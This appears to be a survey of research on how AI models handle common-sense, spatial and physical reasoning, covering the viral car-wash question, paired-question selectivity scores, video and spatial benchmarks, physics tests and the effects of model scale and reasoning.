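Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about a month after the puzzle became public, solved nearly every version of it. It did much worse on a similar puzzle that gives the numbers of Alice's sisters and Bob's brothers and asks how many brothers Alice has. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in its training data. To test whether that could produce such a pattern, they trained a small Llama model on puzzles made from the original template. Its accuracy on most versions of that puzzle rose from nearly zero to nearly 100%, but it still did poorly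 on the one about Alice and Bob. Training on the original puzzle could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude was trained on it, and a month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data.

Models trained to reason before answering did better, but their scores still varied. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. One model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a test of advanced school mathematics but 0.3% on the friends puzzle. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores varied only slightly.

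All these models date from 2023 to 2025. Current models seem to handle altered questions more reliably, judging by how consistently the best of them answered related versions of the questions in Humanity's First Exam.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin, who wanted to wash a car, asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The exchange spread across social media because the mistake is obvious once someone points it out.

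Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reported a larger trial by Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were never right. The other 15 were right on some runs, including GPT-5, which was right on seven.

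Some models gave strange explanations for their answers. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument on the next ten runs but chose walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but chose walking.

A survey company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven models scored higher, and GPT-5 scored about the same. The people had two buttons and little reason to think hard, so some probably tapped without reading. But about half of random taps would land on "drive", so random tapping could explain every wrong answer only if 57% of people did it. Many people probably read the question and made the same mistake as the models.

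A correct answer isn't easy to interpret either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the much more capable GPT-5.1 never was. The small model's answers may have come from working out that the car had to be there, or just from a tendency to recommend driving.

### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, set out to separate these possibilities. They began with seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. For each prompt, they calculated

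score = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to buy coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash should stay below zero at every distance. Li and colleagues also expected the curve to be flat, since distance would no longer matter. If the purpose of the trip doesn't affect the model's score, the curves for the car wash and the coffee should be the same. The table gives results for five of the models.

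| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | First prefers driving, coffee | First prefers driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In all seven models, the two curves had similar shapes, with correlations of at least 0.80, but the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. The purpose of the trip made driving more likely, but six of the seven models still recommended walking when the car wash was nearby and driving only when it was distant.

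GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, but its curve had the same slope as the others. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away (a score of 0.9, which makes walking about two and a half times as likely as driving), so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model getting the question right without treating the car's presence as a requirement.

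There are reasons to be cautious about the curves. The researchers scored each model when it had to give its final answer without first writing any reasoning, and some of these answers are odd. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking for coffee even at 100 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving for all six wordings of the car-wash question in this study, but only once in ten runs in Opper's test. The coffee prompts also don't mention a car, so the word "car" alone may account for some of the shift towards driving.

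### Which requirements do models miss?

To find out how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues wrote a test of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models. In 142 prompts, an obvious attraction, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement. The models got 84.2% of these right on average.

The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on these questions; GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%, and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. Averages were between 82% and 93% for other kinds of requirement, such as that a shop must be open or that a person can't carry a sofa home on foot.

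Nineteen of the situations came in three versions. In one situation, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the details suggested the shortcut less strongly, although the requirement did not change.

### Scoring pairs of questions

If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, and walking is the better choice. A model will change its answer if it takes into account why the car matters, but not if it simply favours driving.

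The 500-prompt test included versions with the requirement removed, but they differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes might have affected the answers. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the person can carry the item. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version.

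They then calculated each model's selectivity,

*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R).

Here *p*(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and *p*(R) is how often it chooses that action after the researchers have removed the requirement. For GPT-5.4,

*S* = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

A model that always answers "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0, although it would score 100% on a test containing only questions like the original. A model that always answers "walk" also gets zero. The table shows seven of the ten models, with selectivity calculated from unrounded figures.

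| | *p*(A) | *p*(R) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective, but the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in its score. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same people's ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

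Pairing the questions changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but ranked fourth on selectivity because it often chose the demanding action unnecessarily. Every model made that mistake more often than it missed a real requirement.

For someone who wants advice, walking to the car wash is a worse mistake than driving 50 metres to buy a gift card, because the driver still gets the gift card but the walker can't wash the car. Selectivity counts both mistakes equally, so it is a better measure of whether a model has recognised the requirement than of how useful its advice is. It can also make a model sound worse than it is, since GPT-5.4's 0.61 means that it chose the better action about 80% of the time across the two versions.

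The ten models again did worst on presence requirements, where an object had to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for each other kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence requirements right, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%, and GPT-5.4 got 47%. Li and colleagues write that leading models haven't solved the car-wash problem, which is fair for GPT-5.4 but less so for the models that almost never missed a presence requirement.

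The researchers also found that the usual way of marking answers can produce wrong grades when a question has been altered. When they gave GPT-5.4 the original requirement and asked it to grade responses to the altered questions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the original requirement, it graded every response correctly.

### Distracting details

Zheng Wu and colleagues found that models often overlook requirements they can state. They also tested what happens when a request contains many irrelevant figures. Each of their 1,145 requests depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The correct response is to point this out rather than calculate a plan.

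Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and the worst model in 8.8%. Models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures rose. These percentages are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote and selected requests until a strong model failed them.

The main evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge comes from a follow-up test. The researchers took cases in which four of the models had gone along with the request, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem in its first answer. They didn't test responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers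 and about 60% of those from several weaker models.

### Do better prompts fix the problem?

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the car wash question with a distance of 100 metres. The model was wrong in all 20 trials when it received only the question. It was right in six of 20 when the prompt added that the user's car was in the driveway at home, and in 17 of 20 when the prompt instead told it to write out the situation, task, action and result before answering. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in those 17 answers, and as getting the person there in the other three.

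In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same instructions, and it was right in all 100 trials of a final check. Jo then tested the instructions inside a commercial interview-coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames the coaching prompt's instructions to begin with specifics, which led the model to answer before reasoning. In one case, it first recommended walking but ended by telling the user to drive.

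Both studies are small, with one question and one family of models. The follow-up didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so we can't tell how much the instructions helped it. The long prompt also had the model answer as a candidate in a job interview, which is unusual for a question about a car wash.

A more serious problem is that Jo asked only the version in which driving is correct, so a prompt could raise that score by making a model favour driving in general. Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three similar prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it choose the demanding action slightly more often when there was no need. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent place or object was unavailable cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

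The same objection applies to the study of distracting details. Telling models to check whether a request was feasible raised their scores considerably. But every request in that test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

### Missing knowledge, a strong habit or an unclear question?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a critic who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't specify where the car is, and a few answers suggest a different reading. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would make sense if the car were already there. But most wrong answers mentioned saving fuel or the short distance, not where the car might be. Models also missed requirements in the 100 pairs, where people had agreed on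 the best action. Ambiguity may explain some of the answers to the original question, including some people's, but not the broader pattern.

If the models lacked the relevant knowledge, they should still fail when someone asks about it directly. After each wrong answer to the bare question, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if the user walked, and it corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials. The follow-up question gives a strong hint, so this is weaker evidence than the model raising the point unprompted, as it did in one of Opper's runs. When Li and colleagues stated the requirement, for instance that the couch was too heavy to carry, all ten models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. The models could therefore use the fact when it was stated, though this doesn't prove that each could have supplied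 it.

The third explanation is that models have a strong tendency to recommend walking for short trips, which often overrides their knowledge of car washes. This fits the results best. It predicts that mistakes become less common as the distance grows, as the curves and the three-version questions show. It also explains why a model can mention the car and still recommend walking, and why writing down the goal first helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. Missing knowledge would explain each of these results less easily.

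Training-data coverage may explain this habit. People often write that it is better to walk than to drive a short distance, but hardly anyone writes that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Ordinary text therefore contains many similar questions, but most of their answers would be wrong for this one. Training on those similar questions would make a mistake more likely.

To test that explanation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of advice about short trips and see whether their answers changed. The car-wash studies tested only finished models and didn't search their training data. Their results can help distinguish a habit from missing knowledge, but they can't show how the habit arose. The human survey also illustrates that a habit can mislead people who can reason about the problem.

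### After a question goes viral

IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky, quoted by the company, says the car-wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". She gave no evidence for this, and discussion on Reddit can't change a model that has already finished training. But a new model may well have learned the answer from Reddit, or its developer may have deliberately added the question and thousands of variations to its training data.

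The date of a test therefore matters, because models can learn an answer from publicity about the question. Opper published its results four days after the original post, so the models that succeeded are very unlikely to have learned the answer that way. A model released months later may give the same correct answer without any reasoning, which can mislead testers. In the Alice study, the small Llama model seemed to understand family relationships after training on one puzzle, until the researchers gave it a slightly different one.

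New questions with the same structure are a better test. Five months after the car-wash question had spread, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time. Paired questions also guard against memorisation, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will get the gift-card version wrong. But the researchers have released all 100 pairs, so developers can now train on those too.

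## How well do models reason about space and physical events they see?

Someone who writes a question about a car wash or a set of tyres has already picked out the few facts that matter, but a model watching a video has to find them itself. To answer a question about Ana's mug, it has to see that the mug is on the tray and not on the shelf behind it. It also has to work out how the rooms fit together, although the camera never shows them all at once, and predict that the mug will slide if Ana tilts the tray. A wrong answer may come from a failure at any of these, but only a failure to predict the slide would suggest that the model doesn't know how objects behave.

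*SpatialTree* (2025) grades perception, mental mapping and mental simulation separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering without extended reasoning, scored between 30 and 49 on five kinds of perception question, 43 and 55 on two kinds of mapping question, and 40 and 48 on two kinds of simulation question. These scores don't show which ability is weakest, because one set of questions may be harder than another. Researchers can learn more by asking the same question twice, the second time in a form that doesn't require one of the abilities. For example, if a model still fails when exact coordinates replace the picture, misreading the picture was probably not its main problem.

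### Rooms filmed on video

The best-known test of spatial layout is VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Four of its eight tasks concern layout: counting objects, choosing the nearest one, giving a direction and planning a route. Three require estimating a measurement, such as the height of a stool, and one requires recalling the order in which objects appeared.

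Nobody can estimate a room's size exactly from a video, so a measurement earns partial credit. The scorer applies ten limits on the error, from 50% down to 5%, and counts how many the answer meets:

score = (number of limits greater than |guess − true value| / true value) / 10.

A guess of 176 cm for a sofa 200 cm long is off by 12%. That error is within eight of the ten limits, so the guess scores 80%.

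People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. The table compares this with models' scores and with the score from always giving the most common answer. The scores for 2024 and 2025 models come from *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026), and those for 2026 models come from *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

| | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 34% |
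| GPT-4o (2024) | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best at launch | 45% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 57% |
| People | 79% |

Neither of the 2026 models was its developer's strongest, so the best current score is probably higher.

Gemini 3.5 Flash trails people by 22 points overall, but that gap combines a small lead in measurement with a very large deficit in layout. People scored between 94% and 100% on the four layout tasks and the one about order, so they must have averaged only about 44% to 54% on the three measurement tasks. Gemini averaged 58% on measurement, which suggests that it estimates sizes and distances at least as well as people do. On the other five tasks it scored between 38% and 68%, and it did worst on route planning.

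Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its answers, then read its explanations for 163 mistakes to see whether the model had misperceived the scene or misjudged its layout. They traced about 71% of the mistakes to spatial reasoning. In one case, a person walking from the door to the bed would have to turn left to face the window, but the model answered "right", the direction in which the camera had panned. This evidence is limited because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

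Giving the model the layout is a more direct check. *World2Mind* (2026) describes a toolkit that gives models a map-like description of the scene. The toolkit improved GPT-5.2's VSI-Bench score by 7.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 17.7%. But a model with a map no longer has to find the objects in the video, so the improvement may not come only from knowing the layout. A better control would give the model a list of the objects visible in each frame, but not how the frames fit together. If the model still failed, its problem would be combining the frames into a map.

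### Answering without watching

A model may also get VSI-Bench questions right without using the video. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the questions to Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, which scored 24.7%. They then divided the questions into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The score rose to 42.7%. The model never saw the videos, so the whole gain came from patterns in the questions and answers. For example, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is two.

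Some of these patterns reflect real knowledge. Dishwashers are nearly all the same size, so a model, like a person, can give a dishwasher's height without looking at it. That is a kind of common sense, but it isn't evidence that the model can measure anything in a video.

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 similar questions about other rooms. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video, and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it, so the model seems to have mostly learned to guess answers without using the video. Its score without the video was about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with it when the benchmark launched, although the two studies averaged their results slightly differently.

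The researchers then removed the 2,768 of the 5,130 questions that were easiest to guess. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored 32.0% without the video and 48.7% with it, a difference of 16.7 points, up from 12.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the easily guessed questions had made the model's use of the video look smaller than it was.

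Guessing answers without the video is mainly a problem with models trained on similar questions. Among language models without such training, larger ones guessed hardly any better than smaller ones. The specialised model in *SpatialMind* scored 72.3% after training on several sets of spatial questions, but we would need its score on the same questions with the video removed to tell how much of its lead over general models comes from using the video.

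### Maps, mazes and rotated shapes

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) describes Apple's SPACE tests, which adapt 15 tasks from research on people and animals. In five of them, the model is first shown a walk through an unfamiliar environment, then has to point to landmarks, estimate distances, choose the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The other ten are smaller puzzles, such as rotating a shape or getting through a maze. To control for perception, the researchers made both a picture version and a text version of all but one of the tasks. The text version shows the scene as a grid of characters.

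When the walk was shown from the walker's point of view, GPT-4o did best, averaging 23% over the five tasks, compared with 15% for random choices. People scored between 83% and 97% on the three of these tasks they took. The next table compares the two versions of five tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the pointing task, both versions show the environment from above.

| Task | Chance | People, pictures | Claude, pictures | People, text | Claude, text |
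|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to a landmark after a walk | 25% | 83% | 33% | 67% | 29% |
| Imagine facing one object and locate another | 25% | 80% | 22% | 75% | 50% |
| Remember the order of taps on blocks | 25% | 100% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| Add two grids of dots by a rule | 25% | 98% | 48% | 98% | 92% |
| Get through a maze | 0% | – | 2% | – | 10% |

Claude remembered the taps and added the grids almost perfectly in text, so its failures with pictures probably came from misreading the pictures. It did badly at pointing and mazes in both text and pictures, which poor perception can't explain. An unfamiliar format might explain it, since few people or models have much practice with rooms drawn in letters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked for this by asking non-spatial questions about the same inputs, and the models answered them well.

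Scores on text and picture versions aren't comparable for every task. Claude and GPT-4o both did better at rotating shapes in text than in pictures, but the text version uses flat shapes and the picture version uses solid ones. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5 scored more than 60 points lower on rotating solid shapes than flat ones.

Apple tested no models newer than 2024. Later models have done better on similar tests, though still not as well as people. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got 50% on a visualisation task, compared with 36% for the best earlier model and about 79% for people. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) found a gap even on a test made up entirely of written descriptions, where Gemini 3 Flash got 59% and people got 74%.

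*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) also varies the form of the answer, because having to describe a scene in words might limit a model's performance. GPT-5.4 scored 61% answering in text, GPT Image 2 scored 54% answering with a picture, and people scored 88%. The gap between people and the best model was widest, at 51 points, on questions about how a scene looks from another position. The comparison between text and pictures is rough because it uses different models, but it doesn't suggest that words were the main obstacle.

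### Events that cannot happen

Psychologists test babies' knowledge of physics by showing them possible and impossible events, a method called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so a baby who stares when a toy passes through a wall probably expected the wall to stop it.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell physically possible events from impossible ones in 1,416 computer-generated videos. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either rolls straight on or changes direction. Rolling straight on is possible only on the clear path, and changing direction only on the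 blocked one, so a model can't tell which videos are impossible from the ball's motion alone.

The researchers asked chat models directly whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they measured

surprise = difference between the predicted continuation and the actual one.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that this measure assumes a model whose predictions follow real physics should have lower surprise scores for possible events than for impossible ones. An irrelevant detail, such as a moving shadow, may also raise the score, so the fairest comparison is between two videos that are identical except for the impossible event.

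People judged 96% of the main set of videos correctly. Guessing gets 50%. The best chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 56%, and the best video predictor, V-JEPA 2, got 58%. The models' scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues tried many settings and reported each model's best result. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98% on the original IntPhys test, which covers similar principles in much simpler scenes, but only 54% on the new one. It may have learned the principles but lost track of objects in complicated scenes, where they stay hidden for longer. Or its success in simple scenes may have depended on something narrower than the principles. Gemini also normally receives only one frame per second, so it can miss a ball passing through a brick between two frames. The researchers slowed the videos down to give it more frames of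 each event, but giving models more frames usually lowered their accuracy.

Researchers could separate these explanations by describing each event as a list of positions over time, with the ball left of the brick at one moment and right of it at the next. A model that recognised the impossible event from the list would have the relevant knowledge, and its trouble would be following the video. IntPhys 2 does not include such lists.

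### Predicting a chain reaction

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models with both pictures and text. Each of the 854 pictures is a side view of a chain reaction about to start. Someone pushes a ball, which may fly off a ledge, swing a pendulum, tip a seesaw or knock over a row of dominoes. The model has to say which people will die, given the rule that anyone a moving object touches dies. A physics simulator provides the correct answers.

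The pictures form 427 minimal pairs. In one pair, a ball lands in a bucket on one arm of a seesaw. The counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.5 in the second, so the seesaw tips onto a person only in the first. A model that gives the same answer about that person for both pictures is right for only one of them.

Ferrara also gave the models hints. The most useful hint set out the calculation that decides the person's fate and the quantities needed for it, but left the arithmetic to the model. The table shows how often five models were right about the person whose fate changes, and how often they were right about everyone in both pictures of a pair.

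| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Whole pair, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Whole pair, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 40% | 81% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 39% | 80% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 16% | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 88% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53% | 5% | 78% | 22% |

Misreading the pictures explains few of these mistakes. On a smaller set of 124 pictures, three Claude models were right about the deciding person in 57% to 59% of cases. When Ferrara replaced the pictures with exact coordinates, they were right in 60% to 64%. Pointing out which step to check raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 58% to 73% but made much less difference to the other two. The calculation raised all three to between 82% and 91%.

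The models seem to have a general idea of how such scenes work. Four Claude models were right 85% to 90% of the time about the people whose fate was the same in both pictures. But they gave identical answers to both pictures in at least half of the pairs, because they didn't account for the small change. Nearly everyone knows that a heavy enough ball will tip a seesaw, but working out whether this ball outweighs a counterweight 1.25 squares wide takes calculation, and most people probably couldn't tell by looking. Ferrara didn't test any people. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models' common sense, but they give good reason to distrust the models' confident predictions. When the four Claude models put the chance of the deciding person's death at 80% or more, or 20% or less, they were right only 59% to 63% of the time.

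It is also unclear which part of the calculation hint helped. The hint provides both a method and facts that no still picture can show, such as the ball's speed when it reaches the ledge. Giving models the speeds without the method would show whether they know enough physics to do the rest themselves.

### Finding the right quantities

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at this question in *TriPhysBench*, which has 410 questions about 200 videos of real events. One concerns the energy of a person's moving hand during a bicycle repair. To answer it, a model has to estimate the hand's speed from the video, find a typical mass for a hand and apply the formula

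energy = ½ × mass × speed².

A hand weighing 0.4 kg and moving at 2 metres per second has 0.8 joules of kinetic energy. A model that estimates the speed at 3 metres per second will get 1.8 joules, more than twice the correct value, even though it uses the right formula.

The six models could search the web and run code. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 50.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 44.4%, with partial credit for close answers. Another language model then graded each written solution in parts. In the three models that Sun and colleagues studied more closely, solutions mostly used the right physical law but often put the wrong values into it. Between 56% and 92% of solutions had a serious fault in identifying the quantities or their sources, while 5.5% to 33.5% had a serious fault in the choice of physical relation.

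Gemini's combined score for answers and reasoning fell from 71% on the easiest questions to 40% on the hardest. The harder questions state fewer of the quantities, so comparing them with the easier ones partly tests perception and search. They also include more comparisons between two situations, which may account for some of the drop. Asking each question with and without the missing values would show how much of the drop comes from leaving them out.

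The test has two other limitations. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to describe the videos and check the questions, which may have given that model an advantage. They also report no human scores, and few people could estimate the energy of a hand without looking things up.

### Videos that look right

Video generators produce events instead of answering questions about them. In January 2025, Saman Motamed, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published Physics-IQ, a test based on films of 66 real events involving solid objects, liquids, light, magnets and heat. They gave each generator the beginning of a film and compared the video it produced with the rest of the film. To allow for chance variation, they filmed every event twice and defined the similarity between the two recordings as a score of 100%. The best generator scored about 30%.

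Realistic appearance and correct physics were largely unrelated. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that another model was least able to distinguish from real ones, but it had the lowest physics score of those tested, about 10%. Viewers notice a blurred face immediately but may not notice that a ball bounced slightly too high, so a developer can make videos much more convincing without improving their physics.

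But a low score on Physics-IQ can have other causes. A generator loses marks if an event starts a second late or the camera moves, even when every object behaves properly. Some generators also received only a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Kang's experiments with simulated balls avoided both problems.

Minimal pairs, which are test cases that differ in one detail, would be another useful control. Ferrara mentions GeoFlip, a 2026 test for video generators in which one change to the geometry of a scene reverses what happens. A generator that produced the same event for both versions would be failing to account for the physics, however good its videos looked. The generators in the original Physics-IQ study are now at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

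### Familiar ideas in an unfamiliar form

A model may recognise an event in a realistic video because it has seen many similar ones. Mo Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out with PhysiCo, published in 2025, which represents physical concepts as patterns in small grids of coloured cells. For example, a block near the top of one grid and at the bottom of the next might illustrate gravity. Models including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 40 points lower than people at recognising the concepts.

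The same models could define these concepts and recognise them from descriptions in ordinary language, so they had the textbook knowledge. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the grids were too unfamiliar by giving models worked examples in the same format and training some on similar grids, but neither helped much. They concluded that the models knew how people talk about the concepts but didn't understand them well enough to apply them.

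The experiment does not rule out another possibility, that a model processes a grid as a list of numbers and fails to detect that some of them form a block. A few more grids might not fix that. Researchers could check by asking the model to describe the shapes and their movement before naming the concept. A correct description followed by a wrong answer would mean the model had failed to connect the pattern with something it had learned. PhysiCo's published results also come from models that are now well out of date.

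ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, goes further by requiring no named concepts. Its small games on a coloured grid come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning by trial and error. People could solve all the games, while the best models at the time scored below 1%. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people, so a model can solve part of a game and still score very low.

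A lack of physical knowledge can't be the main problem here, because each game has its own rules and nobody knows them beforehand. A model might fail because it misreads the grid, explores badly, draws the wrong conclusion from what it sees or can't plan once it knows the rules. If it were told the rules at the start, it would no longer need to explore or work them out. If it then played as efficiently as people do, its problem would have been discovering how an unfamiliar world works, which no test with a fixed question and answer can measure.

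## Did recent gains come from scale or from wider training data?

Models have improved quickly on many common-sense and spatial tests. The best SimpleBench score rose from 42% to 87% in about two years. Larger models may explain some of this, but developers also added text, images, video and generated questions to the training data, trained models to reason before answering, and let them use more computation on each answer. Developers rarely publish the details, so comparing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra can't show which change helped. We would need pairs of models that differ in only one respect, and most of the available pairs are small open models.

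### Larger models with the same data

*Cambrian-S* (2025) provides the clearest comparison of sizes. It describes four video models that went through the same training but have language components of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 50.6%, 54.8%, 57.3% and 67.5% respectively on VSI-Bench, the test about videos of rooms, so making the language component fourteen times larger added about 17 points. Scores rose much more for judging directions (from 47% to 76%) than for counting objects (from 68% to 73%).

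The models' spatial training included no route-planning questions. On these questions, the three smaller models scored between 26% and 30%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (28%), but the largest scored 42%. Size may therefore help a model with tasks it wasn't trained on, though this is one result from one model.

It also matters which part of a model grows, according to some evidence from *MultihopSpatial* (2026), a test of spatial questions that take several steps. Enlarging only the language component brought limited gains, while one family of models improved sharply when its vision component grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Size also can't make up for missing data. When Kamath and colleagues compared models trained on the same web captions, which rarely mention spatial relations, the larger models were no better at spatial questions.

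### Reasoning before answering

Many models can either answer immediately or reason first, so researchers can test the same model both ways. Tang found that reasoning at length raised GPT-5.4's BrainBench score by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0, a gain of about three questions for each model.

Reasoning made a much bigger difference to factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 20% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, with minimal reasoning and 41% with more. Its rate of false answers also fell, so it wasn't just guessing more often. It had evidently learned many facts that it couldn't produce immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 13% to 22%, but its rate of false answers rose from 29% to 48%, so its improvement may partly have come from attempting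 more questions.

Reasoning models don't always do better than ordinary ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two on six tests. The reasoning models did better on four, either because they made fewer mistakes or because they recovered from more of them. The ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logic.

Switching reasoning on and off measures the effect of extra computation but not of reasoning training, because the model has had that training either way. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the training and found that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only with problems slightly beyond its reach. They think this explains why other researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Researchers who found no new abilities had tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers well, while those who found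 large gains had used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

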